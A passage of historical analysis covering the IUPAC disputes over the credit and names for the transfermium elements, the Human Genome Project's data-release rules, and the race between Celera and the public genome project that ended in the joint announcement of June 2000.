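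IUPAC published the laboratories' replies together in *Responses on 'Discovery of the transfermium elements'* (Ghiorso, Seaborg and colleagues, 1993). Darmstadt accepted the conclusions, though it believed it alone had discovered element 108. Dubna thought the panel had undervalued some of its work, but said that its agreement to cooperate obliged it to respect the decision.

Albert Ghiorso and Glenn Seaborg, replying for Berkeley, accepted the finding on element 106 and rejected those on 104 and 105. They complained that the physicists' union had seven seats on the panel and the chemists' union only two, and that Dubna had arranged to be visited last. Their main objection concerned element 104, where the panel gave Dubna credit for chemical experiments of 1969 and 1970, partly on the basis of new calculations and an unpublished document. Ghiorso and Seaborg argued that the Dubna scientists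 had believed at the time that they were studying the 0.3-second activity, which later turned out not to exist, and that the panel was therefore crediting them with a result they had not recognised.

This difficulty is real, and the panel had anticipated it. Wilkinson and colleagues had asked whether a group discovers an element if it measures one correctly but misidentifies it, and compared the case to Columbus's arrival in America. The criteria did not give a general answer, so someone had to use judgement, and a laboratory that lost as a result could reasonably disagree. The panel members replied that they had spent thousands of hours on the work and had no stake in the outcome. They corrected six misprints and changed none of their conclusions.

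### The names

The discovery reports left the names to IUPAC. Darmstadt and Dubna had already reached an agreement. Dubna scientists had first suggested the method Darmstadt used to make its elements, so Darmstadt proposed calling element 107 nielsbohrium, a name Dubna had originally wanted for 105. Berkeley and Dubna could not agree on elements 101 to 106.

In August 1994 IUPAC's naming commission voted 16 to 4 against naming elements after living people. Seaborg was still alive, so this ruled out seaborgium, Berkeley's choice for the only element in the table whose discovery by Berkeley was undisputed. The commission took all its names from the laboratories' proposals, as it explains in *Names and symbols of transfermium elements (IUPAC Recommendations 1994)*, but gave some of them to different elements. Rutherfordium, which Berkeley had proposed for 104, went to 106. American scientists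 were especially galled by the loss of seaborgium, according to Deseret News' *Scientists name calling dispute finally solved*.

After this criticism, IUPAC made the list provisional and asked for comments. The commission then dropped its rule on living people, restored seaborgium and gave element 104 the name Berkeley wanted. It named 105 after Dubna because the laboratory there had played a key role in developing the methods behind several of the elements, and because Berkeley already had an element named after it. The commission called the result a "fair compromise" in IUPAC's *Names And Symbols Of Transfermium Elements* (1997). IUPAC's council approved it on 30 August 1997 by 64 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. IUPAC's president conceded that the names would not completely satisfy every laboratory.

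This bargain was as political as the one over HIV, but it has held up better because no later finding can show that a name such as dubnium, for element 105, is wrong, whereas other scientists could check where Gallo's virus came from. IUPAC has since adopted a rule that an element keeps its name even if someone later overturns the original discovery claim. Element 102 had already set the precedent, and it is still called nobelium although the Swedish claim behind the name was wrong.

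### A standing judge

Between 1999 and 2016 the unions appointed a series of new panels, which used the 1991 criteria to assign credit for elements 110 to 118. The laboratories accepted the decisions, although other scientists questioned some details of the report on 113, 115 and 117, according to Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues (2020), *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)*. The panels are in effect a standing judge, even though their members change, because teams know before they start an experiment who will assess a claim and by what standard. Gallo and Montagnier had no such body, and the agreement between Reagan and Chirac created nothing that later rivals could use.

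Having a panel to judge their work seems to have made laboratories somewhat more patient about announcing names. Scientists had usually published a name at or soon after the discovery, but the Darmstadt laboratory waited about ten years, until the panel had examined its work, before announcing the names of its three elements.

In 2017 the unions asked Hofmann and five colleagues to update the criteria. Panels that judge claims cannot include anyone from a laboratory with a claim before them, but this group was only writing rules, so it included scientists from Berkeley, Dubna, Darmstadt and RIKEN, the Japanese institute that discovered element 113. Rivals were therefore agreeing on criteria for elements that none of them had yet made.

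They kept the minimum lifetime of 10⁻¹⁴ seconds and still gave no checklist. But they defined the time of a discovery as the day the team submits its paper, and they required the paper to claim a discovery explicitly, so a paper that reports only a "candidate" does not count. This would make it harder for a future panel to do what Berkeley had objected to over element 104. Under the new procedure, the laboratories and other scientists have five months to comment on a panel's provisional report, and the unions treat silence as agreement.

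The new rules do little to relieve racing pressure, and may add to it. Discovery profiles remain available when a panel has to combine several experiments, but Hofmann and colleagues want the process to produce a single winner. They call priority "the prize that a research team can win" and approve of competition for it. If two teams have convincing data, a day's difference in submission could decide who gets priority. As a safeguard against haste, a panel can reject a weak paper. It may also use the date of the revised version if the paper needed significant changes.

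The race has continued under these rules. RIKEN has been trying to make element 119 since October 2020 by firing vanadium at curium. Berkeley is pursuing element 120 after the collapse of the US–Russian partnership that discovered the five heaviest elements. Chemistry World's *Berkeley Lab to lead US hunt for element 120* attributes the break to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which no agreed definition of an element could have prevented. In 2024 Berkeley tested its method by making two atoms of element 116 in 22 days. Element 120 should be much rarer, and the team expected to search for several years.

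Neither search had announced success by May 2026, when the rivals met at a conference in Darmstadt. The programme, GSI's *TASCA 26* (2026), lists Jacklyn Gates, who leads Berkeley's search and helped to write the new criteria, immediately before Kouji Morimoto of RIKEN. Her talk was titled "Toward the Discovery of New Elements" and his "Search for element 119".

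## 1990 to 1999: the genome project's rules on data and on finished sequence

The laboratories of the Human Genome Project began writing their rules in February 1996, when they still had 99 percent of the human sequence to read. The panel that ruled on the heavy elements, by contrast, wrote its criteria decades after the first disputed claims. The genome laboratories agreed on what would count as finished sequence, when to release data, which part of the genome each laboratory would work on, and what nobody should patent.

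The public project began in 1990 with money from NIH and the US Department of Energy. It had a planned budget of about $200 million a year and a target date of 2005. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany and Japan also took part, and China joined in 1999. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, so they had a lot of power over the rules.

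### How to read a genome

A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The human genome is about three billion chemical units long. These units, called bases, come in four types, and sequencing means working out their order. The machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred bases at a time, so researchers had to break the DNA up, read the pieces and work out how they fitted together. This was difficult because human DNA is full of repeated stretches, so a piece could seem to fit in several places.

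To address this problem, the project made a map first. Researchers spliced large fragments of human DNA into bacteria or yeast, which copied the fragments as they multiplied. They then used overlaps between the copied fragments, called clones, to order them along each chromosome. To sequence a clone, a laboratory broke its copies at random into small pieces, read the pieces and used software to join them where they overlapped. Repeats caused less trouble because the software assembled only one small region of the genome at a time.

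Random breakage means that some letters turn up in many pieces and others in none. Coverage is the average number of times the machines have read each letter, written 5X, 10X and so on. If the pieces fell purely at random, the share of letters missed at a coverage of *c* would be:

share missed = e^(−*c*)

That is about 5 percent at 3X, 0.7 percent at 5X and 0.005 percent at 10X. Real DNA leaves more gaps, because bacteria copy some stretches badly and more reading does not help with those. People had to close the remaining gaps and resolve doubtful letters largely by hand. This work, called finishing, was the slowest part of the job.

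### A habit from worm research

Scientists searching for human disease genes had strong reasons to keep data to themselves. A search could take ten years, and the first team to find the gene could get the credit and perhaps a patent. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that researchers often kept data and materials from competitors even after publishing. In 1992 the two American agencies told the laboratories they funded to release maps and sequence within six months, which left time to check the data and file for patents.

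Researchers on the nematode worm *C. elegans* were used to sharing much sooner. By the late 1980s about 100 laboratories worked on it, and they exchanged unpublished results at meetings and through a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St. Louis were mapping the worm's genome and relied on the other laboratories to match genes to clones. Sulston's and Waterston's groups did not exploit the data before anyone else could, which encouraged the others to contribute. Worm researchers also gave up less by sharing than human geneticists would have, because worm hormones had no large commercial market.

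Sulston and Waterston at first released only finished sequence, because they did not want colleagues to build on errors. By late 1994 better software had made their unfinished sequence more reliable, and they adopted a policy of posting it daily. But in January 1996, a month before they proposed daily release to everyone else, Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis was posting nightly while Sulston's, the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, was posting only weekly.

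### The rules agreed in Bermuda

The Wellcome Trust paid for about 50 scientists and officials to meet in Bermuda from 25 to 28 February 1996. The organisers thought the island was suitably neutral, according to Wellcome Collection's *International Strategy Meetings*. In the final session, Waterston led the discussion while Sulston wrote the proposed rules on a whiteboard.

Under the rules on the whiteboard, laboratories would automatically release every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters, "preferably daily", and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. The summary published in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* was weaker, with release "as soon as possible" and daily release mentioned only "in some centres". People still came to know the agreement as a 24-hour rule. A second meeting in 1997 raised the length threshold to 2,000 letters.

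The published principles put the sequence in the public domain but did not mention patents. The participants at the meeting had, however, endorsed the view that nobody should patent raw sequence (sequence with no evidence of what it does). NIH wrote this view into its grant conditions that April. NIH could only discourage such patents, because the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and other grantees patent what they invent with federal money. Daily release was more effective, because publishing a sequence makes it much harder to patent later. Patents on genes with a known use were still possible, and the project's own laboratories obtained some.

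Each centre also had to declare in advance which regions it meant to sequence, on a public index run by the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of genome scientists. The 1997 meeting limited these claims. Each claim had to cover at least a million letters and could last no more than a year. A centre could claim at most about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before.

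The 1997 meeting also defined finished sequence. Most of it could have no more than one error per 10,000 letters. The goal was to have no gaps, but Maxson Jones and colleagues report that the meeting would accept one gap per 250,000 letters for the time being. Those limits would allow 300,000 errors and 12,000 gaps in a finished genome of three billion letters. The centre that had sequenced a region was responsible for closing its gaps. Until it did, it had to state the size of each gap and explain why it was still there.

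To check accuracy, the participants endorsed a trial in which centres would exchange raw data and reassemble each other's sequence. Two centres would receive the same data, in the hope that they would compete to find errors.

### What daily release changed

Daily release let other scientists find mistakes early. It also let centres working on adjacent regions see where their work met and avoid sequencing the same stretch twice. It made delays visible too. In 1996 one participant said that many people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see what had gone wrong in the past two weeks. At later meetings the centres compared what each had promised with what it had delivered. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation".

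The centres still competed, but they had less to gain from secrecy or from sequencing another centre's region. Waterston recalled that data did not count towards the reference sequence until a centre had released it. The limit on claims also kept a centre from reserving territory far ahead of its work, as the Central Pacific had done in Utah.

Sulston (2002), in *Playing Politics*, describes a friendly rivalry between the Sanger Centre and St. Louis, in which everyone wanted to stay slightly ahead but the two laboratories shared any better method they found. They had been partners since the 1980s and would probably have done this without any rules. The rules faced a harder test among laboratories that did not already trust each other.

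Some scientists objected to releasing data so quickly. Maynard Olson, whose Seattle laboratory was part of the project, boycotted the 1996 meeting. He favoured open data, but said a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly. Craig Venter, who later led the project's commercial rival, and his colleague Mark Adams argued in *Science* against requiring every laboratory to release data nightly.

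They had a point, since other genome projects managed without daily release. Yeast researchers did not use it, and the mouse mappers had only just moved from a 90-day to a 30-day release schedule. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that what mattered was sharing data before publication, and that daily release was partly an aspiration.

### Germany, Japan and France

Everyone present in 1996 voted for the principles, but only in a personal capacity, and many could not commit their governments. The main obstacle was patents. American inventors could publish a discovery and still apply for a patent up to a year later, whereas European inventors who published first generally lost the right to one. In Europe, daily release therefore threatened even patents on genes with a known use, and European governments wanted their industries to profit from the research they were funding.

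The German research ministry had recruited eight companies to pay for a patenting and licensing agency in return for early access to the data. A laboratory could keep its sequence confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had privileged access for another three. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the project, and Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy wrote to the ministry. They warned that keeping these restrictions would mean Germany was not participating in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20 million unless he could publish immediately. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories, though its other genome laboratories stayed under the old policy until 2004. The ministry later said it could not trace any patent to the arrangement.

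In Japan, laboratories had up to three months to send finished sequence to a government agency, which then took about three more months to check it. Collins, Patrinos and Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust sent a similar letter in March 1998. The agency never adopted a new policy, but it let Yoshiyuki Sakaki, who led the main sequencing group, follow the Bermuda rules under an unwritten agreement. Two other teams finished their grants under the old rules. Genoscope, the French national centre, also had no formal policy. It released the human sequence it produced itself but could not promise the same for projects it shared with other French laboratories.

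The threat worked because no country wanted its scientists left out of the project. It was also one-sided, because the Americans and British were asking other countries to give up patent rights that American law largely protected for American inventors.

### Uneven compliance and pressure from outside

Even the committed centres complied unevenly. In 1997 some were releasing data only once a quarter because of technical problems, and few ever managed to release it daily.

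Because a centre's claims depended on its recent output, the rules favoured centres that were already large, which worried the smaller ones. This advantage mattered much more after Venter's company, Celera, entered the race in 1998. In March 1999 NIH awarded $81.6 million to three American centres. Together with the Sanger Centre and the Department of Energy's institute, they formed a group of five that would do most of the remaining work, on a faster timetable that surprised the other laboratories. Rosenthal, who had fought his own government over data release, had expected his institute to produce about 7 percent of the sequence. He complained that the announcement gave the impression his side was not needed. At a meeting that May, the German, French and Japanese groups won recognition of their claims to parts of certain chromosomes, but only as long as they could keep up.

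The large centres felt the pressure too. Sulston recalls that not all five cared about beating Celera, but those that didn't had to keep up with those that did or risk losing sequence to them. The system for dividing up the work had come to spread the pressure from Celera even to centres that weren't trying to beat it.

Celera could also use the project's data without following its rules. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, points out that in a race to accumulate information, a rival that keeps its results secret always knows at least as much as one that publishes. In her example, a university publishes its part of a gene, and a company that has privately sequenced the rest combines the two and applies for a patent on the whole gene. Although daily release stopped the project's members from gaining an advantage over each other through secrecy, it made secrecy more advantageous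 for anyone outside the project.

### Ten drug companies share a map

In April 1999 ten competing drug companies and the Wellcome Trust launched the SNP Consortium to build a public database of genetic variants. A SNP, or single nucleotide polymorphism, is a place where one person's DNA commonly differs from another's by a single letter. The companies wanted a map of these differences because some might help predict who would develop a disease or respond to a drug. The main public database then listed only about 4,000 SNPs, according to Bioprocess Online (1999).

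The consortium aimed to identify 300,000 SNPs in two years and to map the positions of at least 150,000 of them in the genome. The SNP Consortium (1999) told NIH in July that its budget was $44 million. The Wellcome Trust contributed $14 million and each company $3 million. Members could withdraw only if the project underperformed. Neither the members nor the laboratories doing the work would see the results before the public did.

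This was much cheaper for the companies than working alone. Morgan (2003), in *New Paradigms in Industry*, recalls that Glaxo had estimated the cost of a map with 150,000 SNPs at about $250 million, and each company would have needed its own. The companies could still compete over the drugs they developed with the shared map.

The companies could also have saved money by sharing the map only among themselves, but Morgan explains that companies that produce information together and keep it within the group can violate antitrust law, particularly in the United States. This was one reason the companies made the map public, and they set up a non-profit organisation to produce it. They also worried that someone else might patent the variants and sell the data back to them. Eisenberg gives a less flattering explanation. Other firms had a head start in finding SNPs, and publishing the map may have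 been the companies' best hope of avoiding paying for access.

The consortium held each SNP back until it had mapped it, rather than adopting the 24-hour rule. It then released the results in batches, quarterly at first. In the meantime it filed patent applications to establish the date of each discovery. It planned to convert these into registrations that gave it no exclusive rights but could stop anyone else from patenting the same SNP. Eisenberg notes that the delay also kept rivals from knowing which SNPs were still worth trying to patent. But because of the delay, researchers who needed the data at once had to wait or pay a private supplier.

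According to Morgan, the consortium had mapped at least 1.25 million SNPs by the end of the project. He contrasts its $44 million budget with Glaxo's estimate of $250 million. Cooperation among the companies explains only part of that saving, because they had originally planned to map 114,000 of the 150,000 SNPs by computer, using sequence that the Human Genome Project was already releasing for free.

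## 1998 to 2000: the genome race and its joint announcement

On 8 May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter met Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, and Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, in an airline lounge near Washington. Venter was starting a company that aimed to sequence the human genome in three years. The public project's target was 2005. Its laboratories had agreed to meet a standard for finished sequence and to release their data quickly, but those rules did not bind Venter's company. The two sides competed for two years, and several attempts at a deal failed before they announced a draw in June 2000.

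### Celera's plan

The company, soon named Celera, had at least $300 million from Perkin-Elmer, which owned ABI, the maker of the sequencing machines that almost every genome laboratory used. According to *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002), Celera planned to produce 100 million letters of raw sequence a day with 230 of ABI's new machines, each reading 96 samples at a time. Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre, thought this could match the rest of the world's combined output if the untested machines worked.

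Venter planned to use whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which meant breaking up copies of the whole genome at random, reading the pieces and having a computer join them all at the end. This method needed no map, unlike that of the public laboratories, which broke up and reassembled one mapped clone at a time. Venter's team had already used it to sequence a bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*. Venter recalled in Scientific American that NIH had refused to fund that work because it was certain the method would fail.

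The human genome was a much harder test. It is about 1,500 times as long as a typical bacterial genome, and repeats make up about half of it, compared with about 2 percent of bacterial DNA. A repeated piece from a mapped clone must come from somewhere in that clone, but in a whole-genome shotgun it could come from any chromosome. Phil Green, a sequence-assembly expert at the University of Washington, had published this objection the year before. The public laboratories could also check their work one clone at a time, while Celera would not know how well its pieces fitted together until it had read most of them.

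Venter replied that he would try the method on the fruit fly first. He took aside Gerald Rubin, who led the public effort to sequence the fly, and proposed that they work together. Rubin accepted at once, on the condition that Celera put the fly data in GenBank, the public database.

Celera planned to make money by selling access to its human data and tools for analysing them. At its launch it also promised to release data every three months and to seek patents on only 200 to 300 genes. Scientists in the public project could not see how a company would sell something it was giving away, and they expected it to break its promise to release data. In June 2000 only subscribers could see Celera's human sequence.

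### The public project speeds up

At a press conference three days after the meeting in the lounge, Venter suggested that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead. The project's scientists feared Congress might agree and cut off their funding. Congress had no control over the Wellcome Trust, which backed the Sanger Centre to sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. NIH concentrated its grants on three centres, which became part of the group of five.

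In February 1999 leaders of the five met in Houston, where Collins proposed producing a working draft in little more than a year instead of finishing each region before moving on. The draft would cover most of the genome but still have gaps and errors. Robert Waterston, who ran the St. Louis centre, was worried. The project had already finished about 15 percent of the sequence, and he thought it could finish about half by the end of 2000 if it kept to its existing plan. Sulston sided with Collins, which helped to settle the matter. He argued that biologists could already use unfinished sequence, and that publishing it would prevent anyone from patenting the sequence itself.

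In March the project announced that it would have a draft covering 90 percent of the genome by spring 2000. Celera was then aiming for 2001, so the public project, by settling for a less complete sequence, was now scheduled to finish first. The writer James Shreeve says in Penguin Random House's *A Conversation with James Shreeve* that Venter panicked at first and his staff were devastated. It made matters worse that the public laboratories were buying their new machines from Celera's sister company.

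That was good business for Perkin-Elmer, which stood to profit whichever side won the race. Its chief executive, Tony White, later told *Forbes* that announcing Celera had "set off an arms race" in which everyone had to buy his equipment. The machines cost $300,000 each. The Sanger Centre ordered 30, and the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, another of the five, ordered 125.

Some people on the public side also welcomed the pressure. Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's share of the project, said in a 2013 interview (NHGRI, 2019) that his laboratories had been doing very little sequencing, most of it poor, because their scientists preferred research that led to publications. He said he had known about Venter's plan before the announcement and kept it secret, and that he hoped the competition would force the laboratories to get on with the sequencing.

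### Two ways of counting

The public project measured its progress by how much of the genome its mapped clones covered and how much of those clones it had sequenced. Celera counted random reads from the whole genome, so the two sides' percentages described different things even when they sounded alike. Anyone could check the public project's figures because its data were in public databases, but nobody outside Celera could see the company's reads.

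In January 2000 Celera announced that it had sequenced 81 percent of the genome, or 90 percent counting the public data. Sulston works through these figures, starting from Celera's coverage of 1.75X. Random reads miss a share of the genome equal to e^(−coverage), so Celera's would cover 1 − e^(−1.75), or about 83 percent, close to the 81 percent it announced. The public project had draft sequence for about half the genome, so it probably had about half of the 19 percent that Celera had missed. That adds 9 or 10 percentage points and brings the total to about 90 percent.

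Each step was reasonable, but a casual reader could conclude that Celera had done 81 percent of the work and the public project 9 percent. Sulston summarized the same data by saying that the public project had half the genome mapped and well covered, with each clone read about four times, and that Celera's sparse reads added another 40 percent. Which project appears to be ahead depends on whose data is counted first.

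The share covered also gives little idea of how fragmented the sequence is. The chance that no other read overlaps the end of a given read is e^(−coverage), so multiplying this by the number of reads gives the expected number of gaps. The table assumes reads of 500 letters and a genome of three billion:

| Coverage | Share covered | Expected gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75X (Celera in January 2000) | 83% | 1.8 million |
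| 4.6X (Celera in June 2000) | 99% | 280,000 |
| 10X (Celera's original plan) | 99.995% | 2,700 |

Celera also said in January that it would stop at about 4X instead of 10X. Going from 4.6X to 10X adds only one percentage point to the share of the genome covered, but it removes about 99 percent of the gaps. Celera could make up for some of the missing reads with the public project's data and map, which it had originally said it would not need. It called this a "de facto collaboration", to which Sulston replied that he had always thought collaborations went both ways.

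On 6 April Celera announced that it had finished sequencing its first human genome, and cited elevenfold coverage. The public project's scientists knew roughly how fast the machines worked and did not believe the claim. They found that Celera had counted the whole length of each clone, although its machines had read only a few hundred letters at each end. This measure is called clone coverage, while sequence coverage counts only the letters read. For example, reading 500 letters at each end of a 10,000-letter clone adds ten times as much to clone coverage as to sequence coverage. Clone coverage is useful because the two ends of a clone show which pieces of sequence lie near each other and how far apart they are. But it is not comparable with the 10X that Celera had promised, though many journalists thought it was.

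The public side also used the word "complete" loosely. In December 1999 it published what it called the complete sequence of chromosome 22, one of the smallest. The sequence had eleven gaps and left out one of the chromosome's arms, which consists almost entirely of repeats. The paper did disclose what was missing, and anyone could inspect the data.

These announcements could move Celera's share price a great deal. It rose from $186 to $258 on the January figures alone. After the April announcement, Collins told a conference in Vancouver that for at least two years nobody should believe any claim to have finished the genome. The shares fell, and his office said in a statement that he had not criticised Celera. He then stopped commenting on the company in public. Sulston, whose funding came from a British charity, felt free to continue.

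### The talks that failed

Combining the data made scientific sense, because Celera's reads could fill gaps in the public sequence and the public map could show where Celera's pieces belonged. But the two sides disagreed over who could use the combined data.

Patrinos drafted an early, largely symbolic agreement between Celera and the Department of Energy, and Collins suggested changes. According to Patrinos, the Wellcome Trust found out and was furious, and Varmus berated Patrinos's staff about it at a meeting that Patrinos had been steered away from. Sulston objected to a draft agreement he saw in 1999, which left the question of free access vague and committed each side to avoid "inappropriately adversarial comments" about the other.

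More serious talks began in October 1999. *Rivals in the Race to Decode Human DNA Agree to Cooperate* (Wade, 2000) reports that Eric Lander, who led the Whitehead Institute's sequencing centre, approached Richard Roberts, the chairman of Celera's scientific board. Lander drafted a statement of principles under which the two sides would merge their data, publish together and let anyone use the complete sequence without restriction. He thought a deal was the only way to keep the press from declaring Venter the winner. When the public side arranged a conference call in November, Venter refused to take part if Sulston was on the line, and Collins cancelled the call.

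The two sides finally met at Dulles Airport on 29 December. Collins, Varmus, Waterston and Martin Bobrow of the Wellcome Trust came for the public project, and Venter came with White and two others. The public negotiators were willing to give Celera exclusive commercial rights to the merged data for six to twelve months. Sulston reports that White asked for three to five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble* puts the demand at five years and adds that it covered any improvements the public scientists made later. Celera also wanted to distribute the data through its own website and to control some commercial uses, such as chips for testing thousands of genes at once. According to Sulston, Celera wanted the public project to stop producing and releasing its own data once the combined effort had enough for a full draft.

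White's concern was that other companies would repackage Celera's data and sell them. He told the newspaper that six to twelve months of protection was "pretty meaningless". The public side thought that five years would amount to a monopoly. Two years, say, would have fallen between the two positions, but Celera had little reason to compromise. It could already download the public data for free and combine them with its own. A deal would have protected the combined data from rivals, but Celera would have had to give up control of its own data. White said afterwards that the failure of the talks was "not bad for us".

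For two months Collins tried to restart the talks, but Venter did not return his calls. On 28 February 2000 the four public negotiators sent Venter a letter that set out their objections and gave him until 6 March to reply. The Wellcome Trust gave the letter to the press on 5 March, a day before the deadline. Sulston had expected people to side with the public project once they saw Celera's demands, but the leak gave Venter and White a grievance. White called it "slimy" and said he no longer wanted to talk to the public side. Celera had closed a share issue worth nearly $1 billion the week before, so it did not need goodwill.

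A week or so later, Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, issued a statement that raw human genome data should be free to all researchers. The statement had no legal force, and it explicitly supported patents on genes with a known use. But CBS Radio reported a ban on gene patents, and ten biotechnology companies lost $30 billion in market value in a day. TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000) reports that Celera's shares fell from $189 to about $149.

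A meeting also failed that month. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist on Celera's scientific board, told Wade that he had tried to arrange it without Collins, whom he partly blamed for the failure in December. Venter refused to meet Collins again, but both men came. Zinder says that NIH's acting director, Ruth Kirschstein, had promised that Collins would not speak, and that the meeting broke down because he did. Kirschstein did not remember any such promise. They also disagree about whether Venter offered in March the same terms that he accepted in June. Roberts explained the December failure more simply, saying that nobody in the room had the authority to act as a referee.

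### Four meetings over pizza

The next talks took place in Patrinos's home in Rockville, Maryland. Patrinos was on the public side, but both Collins and Venter trusted him. He was Collins's neighbour and regularly had breakfast with him, and on Sundays he and Venter walked Venter's dogs. In the 1990s he had overruled his own reviewers to fund Venter's work on bacteria. He was also less attached than his colleagues to the rules on daily data release. In an interview with Maxson and Cook-Deegan (2011), he called data release "the religious issue" and said he favoured sharing data but did not think it had to be the same day.

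Clinton wanted the quarrel to end and sent his science adviser, Neal Lane, a note that read "Fix it…make these guys work together". Sulston attributes this to the coming election, in which a continued fight between a company and a public agency could have hurt Vice-President Al Gore. TIME lists the president among those who had been pressing Collins to settle. Patrinos says nobody at his department instructed him to act, and that he told his superiors only in general terms what he was doing. The White House seems to have created the pressure for a deal, while Patrinos arranged the talks on his own initiative.

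Patrinos had been urging Collins and Venter to meet for some time. Collins wanted his centre directors' consent first, but Patrinos told him that the deal would never happen if he asked for it. Venter's advisers also opposed a meeting because they thought they were winning. In late April, Collins called to say he was willing to try. In the *White House Press Briefing* (2000), Patrinos dated the first meeting to 7 May and said that three more followed, the last only days before the announcement.

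Only Patrinos, Collins and Venter attended the first meeting, where they had pizza and beer. Patrinos recalls that Collins and Venter were nervous until they began to talk about science, and that both felt the press had treated them badly. By the second meeting they were discussing terms. The secrecy bothered Collins, who usually told his colleagues about every step. Sulston and others in the project learned of the talks only in early June.

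The agreement had four parts:

- The two sides would announce their results together.
- They would publish their papers at the same time later in the year, though not as a joint paper.
- After publication they would hold a joint conference to compare the results and the methods.
- They would stop criticising each other in public.

Zinder told Wade it was also understood that Venter would not say he had won. The agreement did not merge the data or change who could use them. Celera kept its database, and the public project kept releasing its sequence every day. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome* reported that before the ceremony, White House aides were told to say "cooperation" and "coordination" but not "collaboration".

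This narrower agenda probably did as much to make a deal possible as meeting over pizza did. In December the two sides had tried to divide up a valuable product, and White had judged every term by whether it would make money. In May they were mainly dividing credit, which Collins and Venter could do without White. They also had less to decide, because Celera had finished its sequencing and it was too late to pool the work. Trust had also improved. Celera had released the fruit fly data in March as promised, and Patrinos told TIME that Rubin had reassured the public side about Venter.

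Accounts differ on whose idea the draw was. Patrinos says it may have been his. Wade describes it as Celera's proposal, which the public side accepted. According to *Gene Master*, a review of Venter's memoir in Reason, the public leaders offered a draw because they realised Venter was going to win. Nature's *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020) credits Lander as a broker alongside Patrinos. Most of these accounts come from people with a reputation at stake. Sulston was not present at the talks and strongly disliked Celera. Patrinos later went to work for Venter and was still working for him part time when he gave the 2013 interview.

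### What a solo victory was worth

Wade's article, published four days before the announcement, explains why both sides preferred a draw. Celera could have declared victory alone, because it was going to have an assembled genome many months before the public project. But it planned to sell its data to university scientists, many of whom belonged to the project or depended on NIH grants, and humiliating NIH would have made them harder to win as customers. Zinder and Roberts, though they advised Celera, did not want the main funder of American biomedical research to look defeated.

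The public project could have replied that Celera's genome had many gaps and relied on public data. It could then have declared victory when it finished its own sequence, perhaps as late as 2003, but by then it would have spent three years arguing that the genome Celera announced in 2000 did not count.

Each side could therefore win by its own definition, and each could spoil the other's claim. If Celera announced first, the public scientists could say that it had not finished. The public project might produce a better sequence only after the press had lost interest. A joint announcement removed the risk for both sides. It also suited the White House, which could celebrate the genome without favouring either a company or a public agency.

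Persuading their colleagues was harder. Patrinos thinks Venter had the more difficult task, because Celera's scientists were confident and popular opinion was on their side. Venter told the trade publication GEN in 2023 that agreeing to the draw was "a moment of pragmatism". The decision angered his team, and his wife did not speak to him for a week. He still believed Celera had been far ahead, but thought undercutting NIH would not have helped science.

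### The announcement

The ceremony took place on 26 June 2000 at the White House, with Blair joining by video from London. Sulston says that the organisers chose the date because Clinton and Blair both happened to be free. Venter told GEN that the date depended on when Celera finished its first assembly. Both explanations may be true, but neither depends on when the public project would reach its target.

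The arrangements almost failed the night before the announcement. Venter read a draft of Blair's speech, thought it attacked Celera, and threatened to stay away. By his account, Lane called at one in the morning to say that Blair's office had changed the speech. Patrinos suspected that people at the Wellcome Trust, who felt betrayed, were still trying to sabotage the agreement. According to the White House transcript, Blair praised both the Trust and Celera in the final speech. He did not mention the Sanger Centre, which had done most of Britain's share of the work, and Sulston and his colleagues were outraged.

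Both sides fell short of their own targets. The public project had mapped clones covering 97 percent of the genome and sequenced 85 percent, against its goal of 90. Collins said that finishing the sequence would take about two more years. TIME reported that the project knew the order of only 53 percent of the letters. Celera had 4.6X coverage, less than half of the 10X it had originally promised. Its assembly was more complete than the public project's, but partly because it had used the public data. When asked how Celera would make money from public data, Venter replied that the company had sequenced the genome independently.

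Venter also sounded more moderate about patents. In October 1999 Celera had filed provisional applications on 6,500 genes, though it said it would pursue only a few hundred. On the day of the ceremony he told reporters that the company had filed for about two dozen. Sulston thought the public project had forced this change by publishing so much sequence first. Collins said the press had exaggerated both his differences with Venter over patents and their hostility.

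Sulston is scathing about the announcement. He writes that nobody was really ready, and that the public project had packaged an incomplete result and called it done, as he accused Celera of doing. "Yes, we were just a bunch of phonies!" he says, and he blames Washington politics for trapping them. But he also defends the day, because the public sequence, though incomplete, was available for anyone to use. He noticed, too, that people had begun to talk about what the genome meant instead of who was winning. That shift was only partial, since TIME's article on the truce reported that the two men would appear as equals but that insiders knew Venter's project was "a lot further along".

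## 2001 to 2022: what the genome truce settled and what it did not

Under the truce of 2000, Celera and the Human Genome Project were to announce their results together, publish at the same time and stop criticising each other. They published in the same week of February 2001, several months later than planned. By then they were quarrelling again, partly over who could use Celera's data, a question the truce had left open.

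### Two papers in two journals

Both sides had expected to publish in *Science*. Like its competitor *Nature*, the journal required anyone publishing a genome sequence to deposit the data in a public database, where others could download, analyse and resell them. Celera wanted to keep its human sequence on its own website and spent the second half of 2000 negotiating an exception with *Science*.

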